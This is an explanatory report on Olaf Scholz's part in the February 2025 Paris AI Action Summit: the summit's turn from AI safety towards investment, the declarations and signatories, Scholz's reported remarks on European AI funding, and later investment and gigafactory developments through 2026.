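# Olaf Scholz at the Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025

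## What was the Paris summit, and how did it treat AI safety?

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat and Chancellor of Germany since December 2021, represented his country less than two weeks before a federal election, and his reported remarks dealt with investment. Earlier meetings in the series had dealt with AI safety, meaning work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including misuse and loss of human control. The French hosts had turned the series towards other subjects by February 2025, which matters when judging what Scholz did or did not say.

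### From Bletchley Park to Paris

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and the second took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Both centred on the risks of the most advanced models. France changed both the subject and the scale, as Laura Caroli explains in *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The British had capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, while the Paris summit drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries and included around 100 side events over some ten days. In the title, "action" replaced "safety", which Caroli takes to mean the adoption of AI.

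The organisers arranged the programme under five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety no longer had its own summit and was covered under trust. In a French handout typical of the summit's tone, AFNU (2025) called for AI to spread faster and be open to everyone, with respect for intellectual property and reliable information from journalists.

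### What the governments wrote about risk

The two declarations show the turn most clearly. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union, including Germany, the United States, Britain and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They said this harm could come from deliberate misuse, or from losing control of a model that does not behave as people intended. They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and admitted that the dangers are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do. They wrote that developers of the most powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility, which they should meet through safety testing and evaluations. The governments also planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and then write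 national policies to match.

The Prime Minister of Canada published the official text of the Paris declaration and its list of signatories. The declaration has six numbered paragraphs, and the fifth, which is three sentences long, covers safety. In it, the signatories agreed that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley and Seoul meetings, took note of the voluntary commitments from those meetings, and promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. They named no other risk and did not mention misuse or loss of control. The word "risk" occurs once in the Paris declaration and more than fifteen times in the Bletchley declaration.

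The Paris statement left out unfinished work from the Seoul summit, which is harder to excuse than a short declaration not repeating old points. At Seoul, governments had agreed to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would become severe without countermeasures, and they had hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris meeting. Transformer's *Leaked*, an article that published a draft of the Paris statement dated 30 January, pointed out that the draft omitted these thresholds. The final text is nearly identical to the draft and does not mention them either.

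Most of the concrete measures concerned subjects other than AI safety. Nine founding members launched a platform and incubator for "public interest AI", which is to support shared data, computing power, training and audits. A note in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists the founders as Germany, Kenya, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and planned a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs. They also reaffirmed their commitment to an international scientific panel on AI under the United Nations, so the scientific study of AI stayed in international politics but moved to another venue.

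### Macron and Vance

Emmanuel Macron, the French President, closed the first day with a sales pitch to investors, company founders and ministers. In the full text, Vie publique's *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he announced €109 billion of private investment in France and argued that, relative to the size of the two markets, this matched the large sums recently announced in the United States. He said France had 35 sites ready for data centres and nuclear plants that made more electricity than the country used. Playing on Donald Trump's phrase "drill, baby, drill", he told the investors that in France it was enough to "plug, baby, plug".

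Macron also promised faster permits for data centres, which France would treat the way it had treated the rebuilding of Notre-Dame cathedral, with a fixed timeline, streamlined procedures and one person in charge. He hoped Brussels would simplify its rules as well. He did set limits, saying France would go on defending copyright, human creativity and the protection of children. But he did not mention misuse or loss of control, and he left "smart regulation" for the next day's session with heads of state and government. Caroli of CSIS noted that Macron described the European model without mentioning fundamental rights, safety or trustworthiness, on which the European Commission had based its approach to AI since 2020.

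JD Vance, the American Vice President, went much further on the morning of 11 February. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he began by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and stay free of ideological bias and censorship, that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that the administration would use AI to create jobs. He argued that power plants and chip factories would decide who led in AI, not "hand-wringing about safety".

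Vance said that the loudest calls for strict rules often come from companies that already dominate the market. He argued that large firms can afford lawyers and compliance staff while start-ups cannot, so a safety rule may protect a large firm better than it protects the public, and governments should ask who benefits from each rule. He applied this argument to two European laws, the Digital Services Act on online platforms and the GDPR on personal data. He did not name the EU AI Act, but few in the hall can have missed that his warnings about regulating AI referred to it. Near the end he added that safety concerns would not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters".

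Vance left before the Europeans could answer. Macron changed his tone from the evening before and said in his closing address, "We need these rules for AI to move forward." Oman Observer's *AI development ‘needs rules’, says Macron* (2025) described this as an apparent rebuff to Vance. The disagreement was smaller than it sounded. In *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, Hallam (2025) reported for the German broadcaster DW that Macron also favoured cutting red tape, and defended regulation mainly because people will reject AI they cannot trust. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, also announced that the EU would cut bureaucracy. All three wanted faster growth and lighter procedures, but they differed over whether rules help or hinder growth. None of them focused on catastrophic risk.

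### Who signed and who refused

The official list contains 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Germany is number 19. Other counts differ slightly, partly because copies of the list contain errors. For example, Digital Watch's copy includes Estonia twice and omits Cambodia.

Germany certainly signed the statement, but we can infer little about Scholz from that, because all 27 EU member states signed. A notice from the Council of the European Union, *END OF WRITTEN PROCEDURE* (2025), records that every national delegation had voted by the evening of 6 February for the EU to endorse the statement. So the German government had backed the text four days before the summit opened, and nothing suggests that Scholz negotiated any of it in Paris.

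The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. China signed, which surprised some observers. Washington gave no formal reasons, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. CSIS cites reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vance's speech makes those reports easy to believe.

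Britain objected for nearly the opposite reason. A government spokesperson, quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, said the government "agreed with much of" the declaration but found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on the "harder questions around national security". Baroness Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated this almost word for word in a July letter to a member of the House of Lords, adding that Britain had signed separate summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

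Britain's stated reason for not signing fits the declaration, which is thin on security, but this does not rule out that Britain was also following the United States. Downing Street denied that it was, and its spokesperson claimed not to know the American position, according to Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with. A week before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, had advised in Transformer that Britain should strongly consider staying out if the Americans did.

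### Regret and relief

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, called the summit a "missed opportunity". It wanted the next summit to prioritize keeping democracies ahead in AI, the security risks of advanced systems, and the coming economic upheaval. It also wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety plans, and to have outside evaluators help measure dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, and systems that act on their own. Vance's suspicion of established firms that ask for rules applies to Anthropic.

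It does not apply so easily to the other critics. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, complained to Transformer that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Bradley found it full of platitudes, with nothing concrete on technical research or on government testing of AI systems. Both men were commenting on the leaked version, but the final one differs so little that their objections still apply. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign. Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations for Macron, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and claimed there was no evidence for them. That claim was hard to defend in February 2025. The first International AI Safety Report, published a week earlier by nearly 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discussed catastrophic misuse and loss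 of control as possibilities that governments should take seriously.

Others were glad of the change, though they wanted different things. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, hoped for fewer rules, and Richards (2025), writing for it, welcomed Vance's speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift". R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of Europe's precautionary style of regulation. Three Oxford scholars, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, called the declaration a "welcome shift" away from the safety focus, but they regretted the lack of common rules and thought the summit had missed its chance on global governance.

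More people agreed that the text was vague, and the critics have the stronger case on that point. Even if the earlier summits dwelt too much on remote dangers, it was reasonable to expect governments to report on the thresholds they had promised. Safety still got some attention away from the main stage. Bengio went from one side event to another, and CSIS reports that many of the companies that had made safety commitments in Seoul kept them, though they preferred to show new products on the main stage.

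India hosted the next meeting, called the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The name suggests that the hosts kept to the new direction, and so does Macron's speech there on 19 February. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026), he focused on cooperation between France and India and on India's digital payment system. But one speech by a visiting president is weak evidence about a whole summit.

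### The AI Act and the German election

The EU AI Act, which Vance targeted and Macron wanted to simplify, is the European Union's 2024 law on AI. Its duties depend on the risk a system poses. It bans a few practices outright, places strict requirements on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, requires openness about chatbots and artificial images, and leaves most other software alone. General-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products, have separate rules, and the most powerful of them face extra duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Act took effect in August 2024 (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*, Associated Press), but it applies in stages, and most of it did not yet apply at the time of the summit.

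The first stage of the Act took effect under Article 113 on 2 February 2025, eight days before the summit. It banned, for instance, social scoring and systems that infer employees' emotions at work, and it required companies to make sure that their staff understand the AI they use. The rules for general-purpose models, the part of the law closest to the concerns raised at the Bletchley Park summit, were not due until August 2025, and most of the high-risk requirements were at that point scheduled for August 2026. Nobody in Paris could yet show how the Act as a whole had affected European companies.

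Scholz had little power left at home by the time of the summit. His coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and the liberal Free Democrats had collapsed on 6 November 2024, when he dismissed his finance minister, Christian Lindner of the Free Democrats, after a long quarrel over the budget. He lost a confidence vote in the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, on 16 December, and the Federal President dissolved the chamber and called an election for 23 February 2025. At the summit, twelve days before the election, Scholz led a minority government of Social Democrats and Greens and was campaigning to keep his office. He could argue for a policy and sign a declaration that his officials had already approved, but he would have needed opposition votes for new money or new laws.

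## What did Scholz say at the summit, and did he give a speech?

Before joining the conference, Scholz called for more private investment in AI and said Europe had the money and research to match the United States. He probably gave no public speech at the summit. His remarks come from a single story of 10 February by dpa, the main German news agency. On the second day, while Vance and von der Leyen addressed the summit, Scholz was opening a general debate in the Bundestag in Berlin.

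### The remarks to the press

The dpa story was mainly about the EU AI Champions Initiative, an alliance of more than 60 European companies, including the AI start-ups Mistral AI and Helsing and large German firms such as Siemens, Volkswagen, Lufthansa and Deutsche Bank. More than 20 investors had earmarked €150 billion for AI projects in Europe over five years. Scholz appears in two paragraphs towards the end. None of his quoted sentences refers to the initiative, so it is unclear whether he was reacting to it or dpa combined two pieces of news from the same day. BRF, the German-language broadcaster in Belgium, ran a shorter version of the story that left him out.

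Scholz began by saying that the need for more investment in AI was "very clear". He added that this could succeed "in Europe and especially in Germany", because he said studies had shown "that we are leading in the world in research". He named no study in the sentences dpa printed, and it is unclear whether "we" meant Germans or Europeans. The difference matters for checking the claim, since Europe as a whole could lead in a ranking where Germany alone did not.

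Scholz then said, in dpa's paraphrase, that many of those who had worked on well-known AI models had studied, done research or taught at German universities. He gave no names or numbers. The claim is slightly awkward for a German chancellor because it leaves open where these people built their models. If they trained in Germany and then founded or joined companies in California, Germany paid for their training while the industry grew elsewhere.

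Scholz seems to have had this in mind, because he then said the task was to make sure the private capital market could help successful AI companies grow in Germany and Europe. He said there was "enough money in Europe" for investments on the American scale, and that "these opportunities must now be used". dpa does not quote him naming Stargate, but he probably meant that private American project to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure, which its backers had announced less than three weeks earlier.

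Scholz thought Europe had the knowledge and the savings, but that too little of those savings reached young companies. He did not say how to change that. The story contains no proposal for a law or a fund, no date and no offer of federal money, which his minority government could hardly have made.

The dpa story also includes nothing from Scholz about the AI Act, AI safety or the declaration that his government had already approved. Little can be concluded from this, because dpa chose a few sentences for an article about investment, and Scholz may well have said more to the reporters than the agency used.

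German groups raised a range of concerns before the summit, according to *Gipfel in Paris steckt Kurs bei Künstlicher Intelligenz ab*, a preview from stol.it, a German-language news site in northern Italy. Start-ups wanted urgent action to secure Europe's technological sovereignty, its ability to build and run key technology without depending on American or Chinese suppliers. They pointed to Stargate and the sudden success of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, complained that Germany and Europe were too preoccupied with regulation, which unsettled companies and slowed innovation. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch worried about the electricity that ever larger models consume. Anselm Küsters of the Centrum für Europäische Politik, a think tank in Freiburg, warned that Europe was trying to be both referee and player and might do both badly. In his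 reported remarks, Scholz addressed only the start-ups' worry about money.

### How far to trust the wording

The English text of the dpa story is a machine translation, and dpa disclaims responsibility for it in a notice at the top. The full German original has not been found, and BRF's German version doesn't mention Scholz. There is little doubt about the general meaning, because the quotations agree with dpa's own paraphrase, but two phrases need care.

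In the second half of his sentence on research, Scholz says that "we" also lead in the "scientific management of the challenges" that come with AI. He more likely meant that German or European scientists were good at solving the scientific problems of AI, since his next point was about people who build models. The English could also be read as a remark about controlling the technology's dangers, but the German may have had a word like "Bewältigung", which can mean mastering a task as well as coping with a threat. The sentence is too uncertain to serve as evidence of his views on AI safety.

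The two versions also differ on the sums. The translated quotation has "hundred-billion-euro investments", which could be read as €100 billion, while dpa's paraphrase has him saying that Europe can invest "hundreds of billions of euros". Since he compared Europe with the United States, the larger sum is the more natural reading, but he set no target in either version.

It is also unclear where Scholz made these remarks. The story has a Paris dateline and places them "before his participation in the conference", so they could have been a few words to reporters at the entrance or a statement earlier in the day. They were made on the occasion of the summit, but citing them as a summit speech would be inaccurate.

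### Monday in Paris

Scholz attended the summit. The preview on stol.it listed him among the participants, and the German interior ministry confirmed afterwards that he "represented Germany at the summit", in BMI's *AI meets public administration* (2025), a news item of 14 February. The item mentions no speech by him and no session he took part in. Most of it describes a hackathon in the days before the summit, at which German officials worked on a program that checks public documents for personal data before their release. Such a report might easily leave out a chancellor's speech, so the omission alone is only weak evidence that he didn't give one.

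The public timetable for Monday 10 February has gaps, but the main events are known. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's Executive Vice-President for technological sovereignty, sat on two panels, one about the code of practice under the AI Act and the other about European AI companies and computing centres. Macron was scheduled to speak at the Grand Palais at 17:00, according to the French Ministry of Culture's agenda. His speech, a sales pitch to investors, closed the first day. According to the text on Vie publique, he began by greeting the heads of state and government in the hall as a group.

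Two other events that day were meant for political leaders. Macron invited European heads of state and government and the chief executives of European companies to a meeting at the Élysée Palace, and in the evening he hosted a working dinner for world leaders. The Commission's advance programme, which the news site EU Reporter reproduced, lists both without starting times. The Brussels news service Agence Europe also announced the Élysée meeting in *Paris welcomes Heads of State and European Commissioners for AI Summit* (2025).

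Neither these announcements nor the European Commission's weekly diary, *Calendrier du lundi 10 février 2025 au dimanche 16 février 2025* (2025), names Scholz. The diary lists Virkkunen meeting Macron together with unnamed "Leaders and CEOs", and separately meeting Luc Frieden, the Prime Minister of Luxembourg. But the Commission wrote these documents to show where its own members would be, so it had no reason to list the other guests.

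The Élysée meeting is the most likely place for Scholz to have been, though this is a guess. He was a European head of government attending the summit, and he had just told reporters that private capital should finance European AI companies, a natural subject for a room full of chief executives. Whether he attended the dinner is also a guess; he could have done so and still flown home that night or early the next morning.

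### Tuesday morning in Berlin

Tuesday is much easier to reconstruct, because the Bundestag keeps a verbatim record. According to the *Stenografischer Bericht* (2025), the Bundestag's president, Bärbel Bas, opened the sitting in Berlin at 9:00 on 11 February. After tributes to two politicians who had died, a break from 9:04 to 9:06 and a few announcements, Scholz spoke first in the only debate, three hours on "the situation in Germany".

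Scholz must have begun speaking within a few minutes of 9:06. Friedrich Merz, the conservative candidate for chancellor, who spoke next, said the speech lasted 25 minutes, so Scholz would have finished a little after 9:30. Berlin and Paris share a time zone, and the flight takes well over an hour, not counting the drive at either end, so he can hardly have reached the summit in time for Vance's speech that morning. Von der Leyen was due at the closing session the same morning, and he very probably missed that too. There she announced InvestAI, the Commission's plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission announces €200 billion AI investment initiative*. It is unknown whether Scholz stayed in the chamber for the rest of the debate, or who took Germany's seat in Paris.

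In Berlin, Scholz spoke about the election. He accused Merz of endangering European unity by proposing to close Germany's borders in breach of European law, at a time when American tariffs on steel and aluminium made that unity necessary. He said the EU would respond to such tariffs together if it had to, but he hoped to avoid a trade war. For the economy, he proposed a 10 per cent tax bonus on equipment that companies buy for use in Germany, and a "Deutschlandfonds", a fund of public and private capital for energy networks, heating networks and affordable housing. He also promised less bureaucracy, better childcare, a minimum wage of €15 and lower taxes for people on middle incomes. MNI's *GERMANY* (2025), a financial news service bulletin published just after noon Berlin time, also highlighted European unity and the tariffs.

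He mentioned neither AI nor Paris. He could easily have raised both when he warned that competition from the United States and China would put the German economy under enormous pressure even without a trade war, and that those who clung to old technologies would gamble away the country's industrial future. His example was climate-friendly steel from thyssenkrupp in Duisburg, where he had been the week before. This was one of his last chances to set out his programme in parliament, and it came less than a day after his remarks on AI, so he evidently did not expect the subject to win him votes.

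On Monday Scholz looked to private investors to finance AI, while on Tuesday he wanted the state to help through the tax bonus and the fund, though he tied the fund to networks and housing. An AI company could presumably have claimed the bonus on its computers, but he did not say so. Merz dismissed the whole speech as indignation read from a script and replied that around €100 billion of capital was leaving Germany every year.

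### The search for an official text

Web searches in German and English found no transcript or video of a speech by Scholz at the summit, and no government page on his visit. This is evidence against a public speech, since the government did publish his words on comparable occasions. Bundesregierung's *Close coordination with European partners in difficult times* (2025) is a transcript of his brief statement to the media on 17 February, when he was back in Paris for talks on Ukraine and European security. It could easily be mistaken for a summit speech because the two visits were a week apart.

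However, the government did not publish everything Scholz said. He spoke to the press about AI on 10 February, and the searches found no official text of those remarks either. A short contribution to a panel could also have gone unrecorded. Despite his morning in Berlin, he could still have spoken in closed meetings on the Monday. A German chancellor would normally say something at a working dinner or a meeting with chief executives.

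The nearest official text is *Rede von Bundeskanzler Olaf Scholz beim Digital-Gipfel* (Scholz, 2024), a speech printed in the government's Bulletin. Scholz gave it at Germany's national digital summit in Frankfurt on 21 October 2024, sixteen weeks before the Paris summit. He told his audience that digitalisation was central to every economic development, social process, security question and global challenge, and admitted that this was no revolutionary insight to them.

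## Was Scholz right that Europe has the money and the research?

Scholz was right that Europeans save enough to pay for AI on the American scale, and roughly right about European research, but neither the savings nor the research had yet produced much of an AI industry. In 2025 European developers released two notable models, compared with 50 from the United States, and private investors put nearly fourteen times as much money into American AI companies as into European ones.

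### Research and researchers

Scholz's claim that "we are leading in the world in research" is closer to the truth for Europe than for Germany. The best recent figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In 2024, the last full year before he spoke, Chinese papers received 20.6 per cent of all citations in AI research, European papers 19.5 per cent and American papers 12.6 per cent. China also published the most papers, 17.8 per cent of the total, compared with 11.1 per cent for Europe and 7.3 per cent for America.

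Europe is ahead of the United States on these measures, but it does not lead the world. The figures are rough because they cover only work in English and the database had no country for 39 per cent of the papers. Europe's lead over the United States disappears among the most-cited papers. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, 46 had authors in the United States, 41 in China and eight in Germany.

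Europe does much worse on the count of notable models. Epoch AI, a research group that picks such models by hand for their technical advances or influence, listed 50 American, 30 Chinese and five South Korean models for 2025. Europe had two, one from France and one from Britain, and Germany had none. A hand-picked list can miss models, but hardly enough to close a gap of that size. Companies built over 90 per cent of the listed models and universities only one. Good university research no longer leads to notable models by itself, partly because few universities can afford the computers needed to train them.

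Examples are easy to find for Scholz's claim that many builders of well-known models had passed through German universities. Jakob Uszkoreit, who studied in Berlin, was one of the Google researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. Robin Rombach and colleagues at universities in Heidelberg and Munich developed the method behind Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the London company Stability AI released. When Rombach co-founded Black Forest Labs in Freiburg in 2024, the American fund Andreessen Horowitz led the first investment.

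It is harder to say how many such people there are, but Germany has a large pool of talent. Among the countries that Stanford HAI compares, which do not include China, Germany ranked third in 2025 with 48,520 leading AI authors and inventors, behind the United States with 220,520 and India with 50,460. Germany had 58 per 100,000 inhabitants, close to the American figure of 65 but below Switzerland's 110. These figures are probably the best evidence for a claim about Germany alone.

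Slightly more of these people left Germany than arrived in 2025, with a net loss of 2.4 people as a twelve-month average. The American net gain had fallen from 325 in 2022 to 26. A small net figure is possible even when many people move in both directions, and the 2025 figures exclude anyone who left ten years ago. Still, emigration in 2025 cannot explain why Germany had no model on the list.

### Why the savings do not reach young companies

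EU households saved €1,390 billion in 2022, compared with €840 billion for US households, according to the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. Europeans could have matched all private American investment in AI in 2025 by redirecting less than a fifth of one such year's savings. Scholz was therefore right that there was "enough money in Europe", if he meant only that the money existed.

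Very little of it went into AI companies. According to Stanford HAI, private AI investment in 2025 came to $285.9 billion in the United States, $20.9 billion in Europe and $3.9 billion in Germany. American investment had grown by 160 per cent in a year and European investment by 7 per cent. American investment therefore went from less than six times Europe's in 2024 to nearly fourteen times in 2025, the year when Scholz wanted Europe to start closing the gap.

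Venture capital, the money that specialised funds put into young companies in return for shares, shows a similar gap. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, which uses a different database, reports that American AI firms received $194 billion and EU firms $15.8 billion.

Several obstacles keep European savings from reaching young AI companies. Households keep much of their money in bank deposits, and banks want collateral and regular repayments when they lend it out. A young AI company usually loses money and rents its computers, so it needs investors who will take shares and can bear losing their whole investment.

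In the United States much of that money comes from pension funds. The German state pension builds up almost no capital to invest, because workers' contributions go straight to today's pensioners. Draghi's report put pension assets at 32 per cent of economic output in the EU and 142 per cent in the United States. American pension managers can therefore invest large sums in risky funds while committing only a small share of their assets.

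National borders make the remaining pool less useful. Insolvency, tax and company law differ between the 27 member states, so a fund in Munich that knows how to judge and secure a German investment has to learn new rules to invest in Spain. Many funds therefore stay national and small. Their size matters more in AI than in most industries. The OECD found that deals of over $100 million made up about 73 per cent of the value of AI venture capital worldwide in 2025, and a small fund cannot lead such a deal without betting most of its money on a single company.

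At that point European founders often turn to American investors. Prosus' *The Startup Paradox* says European start-ups rely on overseas capital once they begin to grow quickly, and argues that profits and strategic control then tend to move to the United States. Prosus is a technology investor and stands to gain from more support for the companies it buys into, but the size of the deals is consistent with this account.

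There are exceptions. In 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, led a €1.7 billion investment in the French start-up Mistral AI. This was the kind of funding Scholz had asked for, European money helping a European AI company grow, although it came from a large manufacturer and not from household savings. It was also much smaller than the $40 billion OpenAI raised in a single round the same year.

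Venture capital figures also leave out what established companies and governments spend on AI. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that AI-related investment inside the EU could have reached €294 billion in 2023, about 2.4 times all the AI venture capital in the world that year. The United States is still far ahead on a broader measure than venture capital. *Measuring AI investment*, an analysis on the OECD's AI website, puts spending on AI research and development at about €90 billion in the United States and €10 billion in Germany. The American economy is roughly six times the size of the German one, so relative to the size of its economy, Germany lags much less here than in venture capital.

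### The sums announced in Paris

The funding announced at the summit totalled at most €309 billion. The headline figures add up to €479 billion, close to Stargate's $500 billion, but some of the announcements included others.

| Announcement | Sum | Whose money | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| French pledges | €109 billion | Private investors, many from outside Europe | Possible overlap with the Champions money |
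| EU AI Champions Initiative | €150 billion | More than 20 private investors | Part of InvestAI |
| InvestAI | €200 billion | The Champions' €150 billion and €50 billion that the Commission would add | Includes the rows above and below |
| Gigafactory fund | €20 billion | EU budget and other partners | Part of InvestAI |

The overlap is clear from von der Leyen's speech, quoted in *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026), a study of EU funding for AI. She welcomed the Champions' €150 billion and said that the Commission could "top up by EUR 50 billion", which made €200 billion. It is unknown whether the Champions' total also included any of the French money, because the investors published no breakdown that would show this.

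At most €50 billion of all this could be public money, and not all of it was new. The first contributions were to come from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). The €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories (very large computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each) also depended partly on private investors, whom the EU hoped to attract by using its budget to take on some of the risk.

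The €200 billion equals the total the EU aimed for in 2018, which was €20 billion a year for a decade from public and private sources together. Warso and Keseru therefore overstate the increase when they call it tenfold. The Champions' investors spoke of five years. If all of InvestAI ran over the same period, it would bring €40 billion a year, which is twice the old goal but still far below what private investors spent in the United States in 2025.

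Table.Media's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that the French sum included €20 billion from Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, and potential financing of up to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates. Up to 64 per cent of the money could come from those two sources outside Europe. The sum is therefore poor evidence that Europe could finance AI by itself, though that is no reason to refuse the money, since the data centres would be in France.

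Macron's comparison with Stargate, if anything, understated the French figure, which was about twice as large relative to the size of each country's economy. But Stargate was an intention too, and its backers planned to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029. They included MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, so the Americans were also using Gulf money.

The main difference was that Stargate had a customer. In September 2025 OpenAI signed a contract to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years, starting in 2027, with 4.5 gigawatts of capacity for Stargate (Stanford HAI lists it among the year's main deals). OpenAI was losing money, so the contract was no guarantee of payment. But a builder can borrow against a contract, which is hard to do with an investment total announced at a summit.

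### Germany's part

"The German government played no role in the announced AI investments", according to a photo caption in Table.Media's *Mandate for the new government* (2025), an article published a week after the election. A caption is weak evidence for so broad a claim, but the claim fits everything else known about the summit. Scholz offered no federal money in his reported remarks, and the French pledges and the Champions' money were private. No reply from the German government has come to light. German companies did take part, through the Champions alliance.

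Scholz's earlier successes in attracting AI investment had depended on American companies. In February 2024 he stood beside Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who announced about €3 billion for data centres and training in Germany over two years. Scholz called it "a sound, empowering investment", according to the German Federal Government's *Microsoft invests billions in Germany as an AI hub*. Such investments give German companies more computing power but don't increase technological sovereignty, because American companies own the machines.

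The German state itself spent little on AI, though the amount was rising. Stanford HAI counted $505 million in AI contracts signed by German public bodies between 2013 and 2024, about 40 per cent of it in 2024, compared with $1.6 billion in Britain. The count leaves out much research funding, so it understates what Germany spent.

### What existed by December 2026

Almost two years after the summit, the EU had not chosen any gigafactory sites. The tender did not open until 30 July 2026, and it was for up to seven centres instead of the original four. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) lists up to €10 billion in EU and national funding and at least €20 billion in expected private investment. That is a little over €4 billion per site, compared with €5 billion in the February 2025 plan.

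The EU and the member states would buy computing time in the centres rather than build them, so that the operators had a reliable first customer and could raise the rest of the money more easily. Most of the public funds would come from the EU's next long-term budget, which begins in 2028, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), a press release from the European supercomputing body that runs the tender. Germany is one of 18 countries that signed the agreement to buy the time together, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*.

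Bids were originally due in November. One part of the tender closed on 3 December, but EuroHPC JU extended the other to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The winners would then have 18 months to start operating, so the centres in the extended part are unlikely to open before the second half of 2028.

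Several German groups were interested. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) names Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the company that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Vodafone and the web host Ionos had left another consortium, led by the construction company Hochtief, Seyfferth (2026) wrote on 4 December in *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium*, citing the business newspaper Handelsblatt.

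Telekom had not decided whether to invest. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, complained in November that the terms would secure the use of at most 10 to 15 per cent of a plant, while operators had to reserve 60 per cent of capacity for the public sector. He said his investors could not finance that, according to Bernhard's report *Ausverkauft* for the magazine Computerworld. Höttges had an obvious interest in better terms, but a comment by his colleague Ferri Abolhassan bears directly on Scholz's argument. Abolhassan said that money, land and even electricity were available, and that the hard part was finding enough customers to earn the money back. This suggests that capital was not the bottleneck for a company of Telekom's size, though it was for start-ups.

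Telekom did have customers for a smaller plant. Its AI centre in Munich opened in February 2026, cost about €1 billion and sold out within months to users such as Siemens and Daimler Truck. Telekom is doubling the number of chips for almost €250 million more, which will bring the plant to 20 megawatts. OpenAI ordered 225 times that capacity from Oracle for Stargate, though Oracle has until 2027 to begin delivering it. The Munich chips come from the American company Nvidia, so even this German-owned plant is only partly sovereign.

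The Schwarz Group plans a larger project, a €5.6 billion data centre in Dummerstorf, in north-eastern Germany, that would reach 240 megawatts by 2033 if it gets the permits (Hesse, 2026, *Deutschland bekommt ein neues KI-Rechenzentrum für 5,6 Milliarden Euro*). Here a German company is putting up the billions that Scholz believed were there. Google had already announced in November 2025 that it would spend a similar sum, $6.4 billion (about €5.5 billion), on cloud infrastructure in Germany over a shorter period, from 2026 to 2029.

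Friedrich Merz, who succeeded Scholz in May 2025, made technological sovereignty an explicit economic aim. In its High-Tech Agenda of July 2025, his government set a target for AI to generate a tenth of German economic output by 2030, and in November Merz and Macron held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin. Germany did have a public machine, JUPITER, one of Europe's two most powerful supercomputers, but the EU and Germany had commissioned it before Merz took office.

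Outsiders cannot tell what became of the Champions' €150 billion. Warso and Keseru found in June 2026 that the initiative gave little detail on how its investors would allocate the money or pay it out, and that the EU had no consistent way of labelling AI spending in its budget. It is unclear whether ASML's investment in Mistral counts towards the total.

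## Where did Scholz stand on the AI Act and on safety?

Scholz praised the AI Act as a law that protects people without holding back innovation, although his government had first tried to keep its rules for the most capable models largely voluntary. He mentioned neither the Act nor AI safety in his reported remarks from Paris, so this section relies on what he said elsewhere, mainly between August 2023 and October 2024. In those statements, he presented AI as an economic opportunity and said little about its dangers.

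### The Frankfurt speech

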